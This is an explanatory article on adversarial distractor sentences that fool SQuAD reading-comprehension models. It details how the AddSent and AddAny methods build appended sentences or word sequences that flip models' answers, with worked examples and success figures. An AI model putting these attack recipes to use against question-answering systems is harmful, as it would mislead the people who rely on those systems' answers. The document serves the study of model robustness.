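# Distractor sentences that fool SQuAD reading-comprehension models

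## The SQuAD task and the models that were tested

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. One of its main benchmarks is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which contains more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. By the middle of 2017, the best programs scored within seven points of human readers on it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) showed that adding one sentence to the end of a paragraph could greatly lower such programs' scores.

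In one of Jia and Liang's examples, a model has to name the quarterback who was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII, using a paragraph that identifies him as John Elway. Jia and Liang appended the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence is about a different man and a different game, so the correct answer stays the same, but a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The added sentence is called a distractor, and the wrong name in it is the fake answer. Across sixteen published models, distractors cut the average score from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. The significance of that drop depends on what the score measures and how the models choose an answer.

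### Questions, spans and scores

To build the dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 top-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and discarded every paragraph under 500 characters. Paid crowdworkers then spent about four minutes on each of the 23,215 paragraphs that remained, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answer to each in the text. The instructions asked for hard questions in the worker's own words, and the web form disabled copy and paste to discourage borrowed phrases. This produced 107,785 questions. Version 1.1, the one at issue here, has 87,599 questions for training and 10,570 in a public development set; Stanford keeps a further test set hidden and runs submitted models on it. (A later version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the paragraph does not answer.)

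Every answer in SQuAD 1.1 is a span, or run of consecutive words, from the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Models are given no list of options, so in principle any span is a candidate. About a fifth of the answers are dates or other numbers, a third are proper names, and nearly another third are common noun phrases. Every question has an answer in the passage, so a model only has to choose the best span and never has to judge whether the passage answers the question.

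Two measures score the predictions. Exact match (EM) is the share of predictions identical to a correct answer once the scoring script has put both in lower case and removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that appear in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the prediction:

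F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model predicts "monsoon trough", both predicted words are in the correct answer, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The correct answer has four words, not counting "the", so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, which is 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The exact-match score is 0. If a model predicts "Jeff Dean" when the correct answer is "John Elway", the two share no words, so both F1 and exact match are 0.

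Questions in the development and test sets have at least three reference answers from different workers. The evaluation script takes each prediction's best F1 against any of the references, then averages these scores over all questions. To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the others' as the references. Most of the mismatches they found were disagreements about how many words to include, so the human F1 of 91.2 on version 1.1 understates how well people understand the paragraphs.

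### How the models choose a span

Jia and Liang developed their method on two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, and *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) introduced Match-LSTM. The two models differ in detail but use the same overall steps to get from text to answer.

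The first step converts each word of the question and the passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Both models take these vectors from GloVe, a ready-made table in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. BiDAF adds a second vector computed from the word's spelling, which helps with rare words. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding words. After this step, BiDAF has different vectors for the month "May" and the verb "may".

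Next comes attention, which compares the question with the passage word by word. Write h for the vector of a passage word and u for the vector of a question word. BiDAF computes a similarity for every such pair:

S = w · [h; u; h∘u]

Here w is a list of learned weights, the semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end, and h∘u is the entry-by-entry product of h and u. For each passage word, BiDAF converts its similarities to all the question words into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the question vectors. It attaches this average to the passage word to record which part of the question the word matches. BiDAF also applies attention in the other direction, by finding each passage word's highest similarity to any question word and building a summary of the passage in which the closest matches weigh most. When Seo and colleagues removed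 the first kind of attention, F1 on the development set fell from 77.3 to 67.7. When they removed only the second kind, it fell to 73.7.

Match-LSTM compares the passage with the question one passage word at a time. At each word, it recalculates the weights on the question words and feeds the result into another LSTM. It then repeats the process from right to left. Wang and Jiang plotted the weights for a passage about Nikola Tesla's schooling. For a question about the language of the classes, the model gave the question word "language" a high weight at the passage word "German", which was also its answer.

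In the last step, the model gives every word in the passage a probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. A span's score is its first word's start probability multiplied by its last word's end probability, and the model chooses the highest-scoring span as its answer. If "John" had a start probability of 0.6 and "Elway" an end probability of 0.7, the span "John Elway" would score 0.42. Wang and Jiang's best version considers only spans of up to 15 words, since most answers are short.

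The start probabilities sum to 1 over the whole passage, as do the end probabilities, so any probability the model assigns to words in an appended sentence leaves less for the correct answer. The model also cannot leave a question unanswered. Training adjusts the weights (about 2.6 million in BiDAF) only to make the correct start and end more probable, so a model can learn to rely on any cue that finds the right span on the training questions, even if that cue has little to do with what the passage means.

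Both models also have ensemble versions, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models into one answer. The BiDAF ensemble trains the same network 12 times and returns the answer with the highest total confidence across the runs. The Match-LSTM ensemble has five members and multiplies their probabilities for where the answer starts and ends. Ensembles reduce the effect of random variation between training runs and usually score a few points higher, but they help less with a weakness that all the members share.

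Jia and Liang developed their method on four systems, the single and ensemble versions of two models. They then tested it on twelve more that they had not run while designing it. All but one of these were neural networks from the same period. The exception was the baseline Rajpurkar and colleagues published with the dataset, a logistic regression over hand-designed features such as word overlap and grammatical structure.

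### The standing in 2017 and the early doubts

Progress on SQuAD had been very quick. *R-NET* (2017), a technical report from Microsoft Research Asia on its own system, includes a copy of the leaderboard from 6 May 2017, less than a year after the dataset came out. These are some of the scores on the hidden test set:

| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression baseline | 40.4 | 51.0 |
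| Match-LSTM, single | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 67.9 | 77.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| R-NET, ensemble of 18 runs | 76.9 | 84.0 |
| Human | 82.3 | 91.2 |

When Jia and Liang wrote their paper, the best system scored 84.7 F1 on SQuAD. On Stanford's leaderboard, a system first passed the human EM score in January 2018 and the human F1 score in September 2018. By July 2021, the top entry had reached 95.7 F1.

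Some researchers already doubted that such scores showed understanding. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, proposed that a model could answer many SQuAD questions by choosing a span of the right type that is close to words from the question. Their example asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates in brackets. "When" calls for a time, and of the three spans that qualify, the one next to the church's name is correct, so a model can find the answer without knowing that the passage is about construction.

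Weissenborn and colleagues tested the idea by building models around it. The most literal version, which scores each span for type and for nearby question words and almost entirely ignores word order, reached 56.2 F1 on the development set. This beat the logistic regression but was about 20 points short of the leading systems, so the rule alone cannot account for all of those systems' success. They then gave a plain LSTM model a yes-or-no flag for each passage word, marking whether it also occurred in the question. The flag raised F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. Their finished system, FastQA, adds a graded version of the flag and spelling-based vectors but leaves out the elaborate attention layer. It scored 77.1 on the test set, almost level with the single BiDAF model at 77.3.

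They also examined individual answers and found that the rule covered 44 of 50 correct ones, and that simply applying it explained 35 of 55 errors. One of the errors was on a question that asks for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The Wikipedia passage gives the date of the record high before the date of the record low, and FastQA returned the date of the record high, which in effect acted as a distractor.

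Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that FastQA, and probably the other models too, had mostly learned to match keywords and types. The evidence for FastQA is good, though it comes more from the errors than from the correct answers, since a careful reader would also choose answers of the right type near the question's words. The evidence for the other models is indirect, because similar scores do not prove similar methods. Some of what Seo and colleagues reported about BiDAF is also consistent with this conclusion. Once the LSTM had adjusted the word vectors, the passage words nearest to "When" in a question were mostly years, such as 1945 and 1991, and those nearest to "Who" included many personal names. Seo and colleagues presented this as a sign that the model had learned a suitable representation, but a model that matched types would also need these groupings.

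How well such matching works depends on how much of the passage a question involves. Min, Zhong and colleagues wanted to build a model that reads only selected sentences. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018), they checked 50 random questions from the development set by hand and judged 49 answerable from the passage. Of those, 45 (92%) needed only one sentence, three needed two, and one needed three or more. The sample is small, so the true share of single-sentence questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. But the result roughly agrees with that of Rajpurkar and colleagues, who labelled 192 questions two years earlier and found that 13.6% required reasoning across sentences, including cases where the reader only has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

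Even when one sentence is enough to answer a question, the reader must still find that sentence and choose the right words within it. Finding it is fairly easy. The average passage has only five sentences, and when Min and colleagues ranked them by TF-IDF, an old search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, the sentence with the answer came first 81.2% of the time. The logistic regression baseline found the right sentence in 79.3% of cases and *R-NET* in over 92%. Min and colleagues also trained and tested a strong model, DCN+, on the answer sentence alone. It scored 85.1 F1, against 83.1 with the whole passage, so the other sentences slightly hurt its performance overall.

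In an ordinary SQuAD passage, the sentence that most resembles the question usually answers it. A model can score well by relying on this resemblance, and scores on the standard test set do little to show whether it can do more. Jia and Liang cited Weissenborn and colleagues on this point and set out to make resemblance an unreliable guide by adding a sentence that closely resembles the question but does not answer it.

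## How the distractor sentences were made

An ordinary SQuAD score averages a model's performance over unaltered Wikipedia passages. Jia and Liang wanted the same average for passages altered to make models fail. They defined both scores the same way so that the difference between them would be easy to interpret.

Each test example has a passage p, a question q and a correct answer a. A model f reads p and q and returns an answer, and v is the F1 between that answer and a. On a test set D, the model's standard accuracy is

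Acc(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v((p, q, a), f)

where the sum runs over every example in D. An adversary A is a function that takes an example and returns an altered one, (p′, q′, a′). Some adversaries also take the model f as an input, so that they can fit the alteration to its weaknesses. The adversarial accuracy is the average over the altered examples:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

This number means little unless A follows some rules. An adversary that deleted the answer from every passage would reduce any model's score to zero without revealing anything about the model. Jia and Liang therefore required each altered example to be valid, meaning that a person who read p′ would still judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′. They also required it to be "close" to the original example, though they never defined closeness exactly.

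### Adding text instead of changing it

The idea of an adversary came from computer vision. In a well-known example that Jia and Liang showed in their conference talk, a model labels a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After researchers add noise to the photograph, the model labels it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. People cannot see the noise, so the correct label is still panda.

The nearest equivalent of invisible noise in text is a paraphrase, such as "decreased" in place of "declined", although a reader can still see every changed word. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing because computers could not yet do it reliably, and most small edits to a sentence change its meaning. Many words also have no good substitute, so an adversary has few variants to try.

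Jia and Liang used concatenative adversaries, which add a new sentence s to the end of the passage, turning (p, q, a) into (p + s, q, a). The question, the correct answer and all the original evidence stay the same, so the altered example is valid as long as s does not contradict the correct answer. They call such a sentence "compatible".

In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question asks after what year the number of new Huguenot colonists declined, and the passage gives the answer as 1700. A sentence saying that this number declined after 1675 would not be compatible with the passage, because it would contradict it and leave a reader no way to choose between the two years. Changing "new" to "old" and "Huguenot" to "Acadian" makes the sentence about other people, so 1700 remains the only correct answer. The finished distractor was "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the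 year of 1675." The BiDAF ensemble answered 1675. It treated a statement with a different meaning as if it answered the question, which Jia and Liang call overstability.

Jia and Liang call their choice to put the distractor sentence at the end "somewhat arbitrary". They could have put it at the beginning, but readers expect a paragraph's first sentence to introduce its topic. The middle is riskier, because a new sentence there can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. For instance, the Super Bowl passage has a sentence about Peyton Manning followed by one that begins "He is also the oldest quarterback". If the Jeff Dean sentence came between them, "He" would seem to refer to Jeff Dean, and the passage would be wrong about who holds the record.

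### AddSent

AddSent, the main method, makes a grammatical sentence that closely resembles the question. A program carries out the first three steps, and paid crowdworkers carry out the fourth. Jia and Liang explain the method with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program starts by changing what the question is about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, the table of word vectors that BiDAF and Match-LSTM also use. "Nearest" here means the smallest straight-line distance between two vectors of 100 numbers each. The nearest word to a name is often a name of the same sort. In this question, "ABC" becomes "NBC", its neighbour in GloVe, and "domestic" becomes "foreign", its antonym in WordNet:

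*What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?*

The new word should also be the same part of speech as the old one. The program uses CoreNLP, Stanford's package for grammatical analysis, to identify the old word's part of speech. It then goes through the 100 nearest words until it finds one that usually has that part of speech in the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-labelled text. If none fits, it takes the closest word.

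If the program cannot change any word in the question, it returns the original example, because a statement built from an unchanged question would contradict the correct answer.

TextFlint, a later toolkit for altering test data, includes an *MRC Sample Class* that borrows heavily from the original program and preserves some of its finer details. The class rejects any GloVe neighbour that shares a stem with the old word, since the two might mean nearly the same thing. It also has a few fixed swaps, such as "US" for "UK" and "smallest" for "largest", and a list of words it never changes, including "record", "war" and "bowl". The inclusion of "bowl" probably explains why "Super Bowl" became the odd "Champ Bowl" in the Jeff Dean sentence.

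Next, the program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, based mostly on CoreNLP's labels for names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. CoreNLP labelled the correct answer to the ABC question as a singular proper noun, but not as any particular kind of name, so the program uses the fake answer for singular proper nouns, "Central Park".

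TextFlint's version goes down a list of 24 rules and uses the first that applies. These are some of them:

| When the rule applies | Fake answer |
|---|---|
| The correct answer is a person | Jeff Dean |
| The correct answer is a place | Chicago |
| The correct answer is an organisation | Stark Industries |
| The correct answer is all in capitals | LSTM |
| The question begins with "when" | 1956 |
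| The question begins with "how many" | 42 |
| The correct answer ends in a singular proper noun | Central Park |
| The correct answer ends in a plural common noun | hamsters |
| Nothing else applies | aliens |

This list has no separate rules for dates and numbers, but the original program probably did, since the finished sentences contain fake dates such as 1675. For most other types, the fake answer is the same throughout the dataset. Every place, for example, is replaced with "Chicago". This repetition does no harm when testing models that have never seen the distractors, but it matters if the same sentences are used as training data. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, therefore designed a variant called AddSentDiverse, which varies the fake answers and the distractors' positions.

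The program then combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. It uses a constituency parse, which is a tree that groups the words of a sentence into phrases, and about 50 handwritten rules that match patterns in such trees. The ABC question consists of "what", a noun phrase ("NBC division") and a verb phrase ("handles foreign television distribution"). The rule for this pattern is

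what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]? → The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase].

and its output is

*The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.*

Central Park has no television division, so the statement is absurd. It is still grammatical, shares four words with the original question ("division", "handles", "television" and "distribution"), and has a proper noun where the answer would be.

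Other rules cover other kinds of question. TextFlint's version, for example, turns a question like "how deep is the lake" into "the lake is [answer] deep". If no pattern matches, a fallback rule replaces the question phrase with the answer.

According to the instructions that Jia and Liang published with their code, finding the nearby words for SQuAD's whole training set takes about an hour and the grammatical analysis takes another hour. Generating the sentences then takes about seven minutes.

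### What the crowdworkers did

The program's sentences are often clumsy or wrong, because the rules don't cover every construction and the parser makes mistakes. In AddSent's last step, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each edit the sentence independently. Three other workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible. This leaves zero to five sentences for each question. If none remain, AddSent returns the original example.

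AddSent's remaining task is to pick one of the approved sentences. It adds each in turn to the passage, runs the model, and keeps the sentence that gives the lowest score. If S is the set of approved sentences, the choice is

s* = the s in S that minimises v((p + s, q, a), f)

A model therefore gets credit for a question only to the extent that it withstands every approved version, including small differences in wording.

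The second worked example, about Nikola Tesla, shows why the editing was necessary. In the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raise money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić to study in Prague. The model at first gives the correct answer, Prague.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Original question | What city did Tesla move to in 1880? |
| After the word swaps | What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881? |
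| Fake answer | Chicago |
| Program's statement | Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881. |
| Edited statement | Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. |

AddSent changed only the name and the year, because it does not alter verbs and found no antonym for "city". One of TextFlint's rules would produce the muddled word order in the program's statement. For questions that begin "what … did", the rule puts the subject first, then the verb, the answer phrase, and any leftover words, which here are "to in 1881". Any of the five workers could easily fix this, and their fixes differed. Jia and Liang list "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago" as further versions. When the edited sentence from the table is added to the end of the passage, the model's answer changes from Prague to Chicago.

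Workers sometimes did more than fix the grammar. In the sentence about Jeff Dean, he "had jersey number 37", although the question is about a quarterback's age and doesn't mention a jersey. Presumably the program produced a clumsy statement about a quarterback who "was 37", and a worker took 37 to be a jersey number.

Jia's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), compares AddSent's sentences to minimal pairs, the linguist's term for two expressions that differ in one small respect. A distractor differs only slightly from a sentence that would answer the question, and a reader has to notice that difference to reject it. The Tadakatsu sentence fits this description well, but the Jeff Dean sentence fits it less well because it replaces an age with a jersey number.

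Jia and Liang ran their experiments on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the SQuAD development set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 examples in the AddSent file and 1,787 in the AddOneSent file. Unaltered examples keep their SQuAD label, while altered ones have an extra tag that identifies the worker. These labels suggest that each file includes all 1,000 questions in their original form, though the card does not state this. If so, 787 questions received at least one approved sentence, and there were 2,560 approved sentences in total, or a little over three for each of those questions.

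The other 213 of the 1,000 questions would then have stayed unchanged. A model keeps its original score on those, so the average over all 1,000 understates how much its score drops on the questions that received a distractor.

Some sentences that passed the filter still had errors. An example on the card pairs a question about the day of the Super Bowl with the distractor "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991". Neither the editor nor the three checkers fixed the missing space after the comma. Such slips don't change the meaning, but Jia and Liang later checked by hand for a more serious problem, distractors that did answer the question.

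### AddOneSent

AddSent uses the model to choose a sentence, so the sentence can differ from one model to the next. Jia and Liang also made AddOneSent, which doesn't use the model. It picks a sentence at random from the same pool of approved sentences, so every model is tested on the same altered passage.

AddOneSent is the simplest of the tests to interpret because nobody has searched for the input on which a particular model does worst. A drop in a model's score must therefore come from something the tested models have in common. Earlier attacks of this type in computer vision needed some access to the model or to training data, whereas AddOneSent relies only on the guess that models will mistake a similar sentence for a relevant one.

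The random sentence that AddOneSent uses is always one that AddSent would have tried, so a model can never score higher under AddSent than under AddOneSent on the same questions. The gap between the two scores shows how much the choice of wording matters.

### AddAny

AddSent tries only a handful of sentences, all of them grammatical and all on the same pattern. AddAny drops both restrictions and searches for any sequence of ten words that makes the model fail. It works as follows:

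1. Fill ten positions with random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English texts.
2. Go through the ten positions in random order. At each one, make a set of candidates from 20 randomly drawn common words and all the words in the question.
3. Try every candidate in that position, leaving the other nine words as they are. Each time, append the ten words to the passage and get the model's probabilities for all possible answers. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1.
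4. Stop as soon as the model's most probable answer has an F1 of zero.
5. Otherwise, start another round at step 2, up to a total of six. If three rounds have not succeeded, add four new random sequences and search all five in parallel for the remaining rounds.

The expected F1 is the average F1 of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. If P(b) is the probability that the model assigns to an answer b after reading the passage with the added words, then

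expected F1 = Σ P(b) × F1(b, a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The search uses this average because the F1 of the top answer alone would give it too little guidance. Suppose a model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.9, and one new word lowers this to 0.7, with the rest going to answers that share no words with it. The top answer is still "Prague", so its F1 is still 1 and the new word seems to have achieved nothing. The expected F1, however, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7. The search can therefore recognise a useful change long before the model's answer flips, and can build on it at the next position.

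Jia and Liang say the search can take thousands of model runs per question, and they give this as the reason for testing on 1,000 questions instead of the full development set. The Tesla question, for example, has eight words, so each position has up to 28 candidates and each round needs up to 280 runs per sequence. If the search never succeeds early, three rounds with one sequence and three more with five come to 5,040 runs.

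In their talk, Jia and Liang showed a search on the Tesla question against the BiDAF ensemble. It began with the ten words "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process", and the model still answered "Prague". The search then swapped in two words from the question, replacing "theory" with "city" and "applied" with "what". It ended with "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the model answered "medical".

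Seven of the ten words in that sequence are "what", "city" or "move", each of them repeated, and an eighth is "1880". The search chose these words because they lowered the expected F1, not because it was instructed to imitate the question. This suggests that overlap with the question strongly influences the model's choice of answer even when the words don't form a sentence. The model's answer, "medical", is not even a city. On the Huguenot question, the search found a ten-word sequence ending in "1961", and the model gave that as the year.

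No person edits or approves these sequences, and the procedure does not prevent them from contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang relied on the sequences being gibberish, since text that makes no statement cannot be evidence for a different answer. They later checked a sample to make sure.

### AddCommon

AddSent and AddAny both put words from the question into the added text. To test whether a model could fail without those words, Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, a version of AddAny whose candidates are only randomly drawn common words.

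Some overlap is still possible, because a question can contain common words. On the Tesla question, Jia and Liang report that AddCommon produced "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the BiDAF ensemble answered "york hotel". The sequence shares "move" with the question, and it also contains "york" and "hotel", which at least have to do with places. For a question about where someone claimed a blueprint was stored, the model answered "near policy", which has the form of an answer to "where" but no meaning.

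One case is harder to explain. The question asks which act sets the terms for judging whether someone is too insane to sit in the Scottish Parliament, and the correct answer is a mental health act from 2003. When AddCommon added "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor", the model switched to the British Nationality Act 1981, which the original passage mentions in another connection. Added text can therefore change which part of the original passage the model selects, even when it contains no tempting answer.

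### What each method needs from the model

| Method | Added text | Human work | Information from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One grammatical sentence | Editing and approval | None |
| AddSent | One grammatical sentence | Editing and approval | Its answer for each approved sentence, at most five |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words | None | Probabilities for all answers, up to thousands of times |
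| AddCommon | Ten common words | None | Probabilities for all answers, up to thousands of times |

AddSent treats the model as a black box and needs only its answers, so it would work on a system that runs on someone else's computer. AddAny and AddCommon also need the model's probabilities. Jia and Liang could not get these from all of the twelve models they had held back for testing, so they used the two search methods only on the four systems they had developed them with. Attacks on image models commonly use even more access to the model. They rely on gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output, and therefore what to change, whereas AddAny has to find this out by trial and error.

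The methods also differ in what a model's failure shows. AddAny fits its ten words to one model and one question, so its success proves that a harmful sequence exists but is weak evidence of how often the model would go wrong on text not designed for it. AddSent and AddOneSent follow the same procedure for every model and produce sentences that a person could have written. The released AddSent file contains all the approved sentences, so anyone can run a new model on each one and take the lowest score for each question.

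## Overstability, and whether the correct answer stays correct

If a model changes its answer from "Prague" to "Chicago" after reading a distractor about Tadakatsu, it has made a mistake only if "Prague" is still correct. Every distractor in the test must likewise leave the original answer correct. Jia and Liang's argument that theirs do starts with overstability, the kind of mistake they thought the models were making.

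### Two opposite weaknesses

A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when a change in the input has not changed the meaning. The image model that took a panda for a gibbon had this weakness. A model is overstable if it gives the same answer even though a change in the text has changed the meaning. Jia and Liang compared the two in a table, reproduced here with descriptions in place of the photographs:

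| | Image classification | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Possible input | A photograph | Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880. |
| Similar input | The same photograph with faint noise | Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. |
| Meaning | Same | Different |
| Model's mistake | Considers the two different | Considers the two the same |
| Weakness | Oversensitivity | Overstability |

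The table's sentence about Tesla is not in the passage. If it were, "Chicago" would be a correct answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to Jia and Liang, the model treats the Tadakatsu sentence as if it were the Tesla one.

*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) instead groups distracting sentences with typos and paraphrases, as changes that preserve meaning and expose oversensitivity. The two labels rest on different comparisons. The passage supports the same answer with or without the distractor, so a model that changes its answer is oversensitive to the addition. But if it changes its answer because it cannot tell the distractor from a sentence that answers the question, it is overstable to the difference between those two sentences. Overstability is therefore an explanation of the failure, and it needs evidence beyond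 the failure itself.

In a later experiment, Welbl and colleagues left the passage alone and changed the question so that the passage no longer answered it. They used a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and could therefore reply that a question has no answer. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT gave the correct answer, "San Mateo", with 98% probability. Asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to after the Spanish attack, it gave the same answer with 99% probability. By swapping names this way, Welbl and colleagues could make BERT give the same answer with higher probability on up to 55% of the questions they attacked.

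The other experiment removed the passage. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) paired 57 of Jia and Liang's distractors with their questions and had models judge whether each sentence answered its question. The right response was always no. The large version of BERT was right on 6 of the 57, far below the roughly half expected from guessing. The distractors had no correct sentence to compete with, so BERT was mistaking the distractors themselves for answers. ELECTRA and T5 were each right on 30.

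A model can be both oversensitive and overstable. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, tests the two weaknesses separately. Its baseline models changed their answers on about 16% to 22% of paraphrased questions, and their scores fell further on the questions that test overstability. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports both weaknesses in programs that grade essays.

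Oversensitivity also persists in more recent language models. *perturber* (2026) lists twelve cases in which an edit such as a doubled space or a typo turned a correct answer into a wrong one, even though a separate language model judged that the meaning had not changed. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### The trouble with paraphrase

Jia and Liang rejected a test based on paraphrase, which would have looked for oversensitivity, partly because edits so often change a sentence's meaning. Later attempts to attack models with small, supposedly harmless word changes suggest their concern was justified.

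In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether the sentiment of texts altered by nine such attacks was positive or negative. They gave the intended label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals. For five of the nine attacks, people would have mislabeled more than a quarter of the texts.

*Adversarial GLUE* reports that about 90% of automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people, but the details are less extreme. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples because they did not fool other models or changed too many words. Human annotators then rejected roughly half or more of the rest, which is still a high rejection rate for edits that were supposed to preserve meaning.

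Automating the check has not solved the problem. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two language models to judge whether edited texts were acceptable. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge accepted 44–72% of the placebo edits and the other accepted 88–97%.

Someone has to check that an added sentence does not answer the question, but this is easier than checking that a rewritten passage still means exactly what it did before.

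### How people did on the altered passages

Jia and Liang showed each passage and question to three crowdworkers, who copied the answer from the text. They used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed. These were the scores:

| Passages | Human F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | −3.4 |
| AddSent | 79.5 | −13.1 |

AddSent is not supposed to mislead people, and much of the 13.1-point drop in human scores comes from the way it is scored. Each question gets its lowest score across up to five versions of the passage. A different group of workers read each version, so more groups mean more chances for someone to make a mistake.

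Suppose that a group gets any question wrong 5% of the time, whatever the passage says. With one version, the expected score is 95. With five versions and only the worst result counting, the workers get credit only if all five groups are right. The probability of that is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the expected score falls to 77, although no distractor has misled anyone.

A rough version of this calculation also fits the real results. The labels in the released files suggest that 787 of the 1,000 questions had distractors, about 3.25 each. If people scored 92.6 on the other 213 questions, the AddOneSent result implies a score of about 88.3 on the 787. If different groups made their mistakes independently, taking the worst of 3.25 versions would lower that score to about 67 (0.883^3.25 ≈ 0.67) and the overall score to about 72. If every group missed the same questions, the overall score would stay at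 AddOneSent's 89.2. The actual AddSent score, 79.5, lies between the two. The error rate on single altered passages is therefore enough to explain it, even if no wording was especially misleading to people.

Jia and Liang therefore consider AddOneSent the more meaningful test for people. It is also the fairer basis for comparing people with models, because a trained model always gives the same answer for the same passage, so random slips do not lower its worst-case score as they do for people. People lost 3.4 points under AddOneSent, while each of the sixteen models lost at least 20.

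Jia and Liang looked at questions that people had answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly under AddSent. Only 27.3% of these wrong answers came from the distractor, compared with 96.6% for the models. People may still have been slightly drawn to the distractor. An average passage has five sentences, so a careless answer picked at random from the altered passage would come from the distractor only about one time in six.

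Plausible wrong answers can fool people too. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote questions that the passage does not answer and marked a tempting span for each. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that when people mistakenly answered such a question, 46.4% of their answers matched the tempting span exactly, compared with between 48.6% and 55.0% for the three systems tested. These questions are harder in one respect, because the passage contains no correct answer to compete with the tempting one.

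Workers in Jia and Liang's human test had to select an answer, so they had no option to report that a passage now gave two answers or contradicted itself. Later studies of other altered passages added that option. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), annotators could mark a question as unanswerable and give a reason, such as "conflicting information" or "multiple correct options". They judged close to 100% of the sampled questions valid. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) had two people answer each question, let them leave it blank, and brought in a third if they disagreed.

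### Distractors that do answer the question

Jia and Liang also read the distractors for 100 random questions that the BiDAF ensemble had answered correctly at first but wrongly under AddSent. They found one distractor that a reader could take as an answer. AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means almost the same thing, so the new sentence contradicted the correct answer. Seven other distractors had minor grammar errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", but none was hard to understand.

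Jia and Liang were right to check the model's failures, because the model will often be marked wrong when a distractor really answers the question. They found one such distractor in 100 failures, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even at that rate, bad distractors would account for only about 2 of the 46 points that the BiDAF ensemble lost. The main weakness of the check is that Jia and Liang judged their own material and reported no independent second reading.

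The "Islamic" case shows that a name's nearest neighbour in GloVe can mean nearly the same thing, which is a risk built into the method. TextFlint's later rule about shared stems would not catch this pair. Human editing and filtering reduce the risk but did not prevent the problem here.

Welbl and colleagues swapped expressions in questions, and no one filtered the results by hand. In a sample of successful attacks that they later checked, 5% of the swaps of names, dates and similar expressions left the correct answer unchanged, including one that replaced "annual" with "every year". The figure was 15% for swaps based only on part of speech. Jia and Liang's distractors relied mostly on the first, safer kind of change, with an altered name in 75 of the 100 failures they examined.

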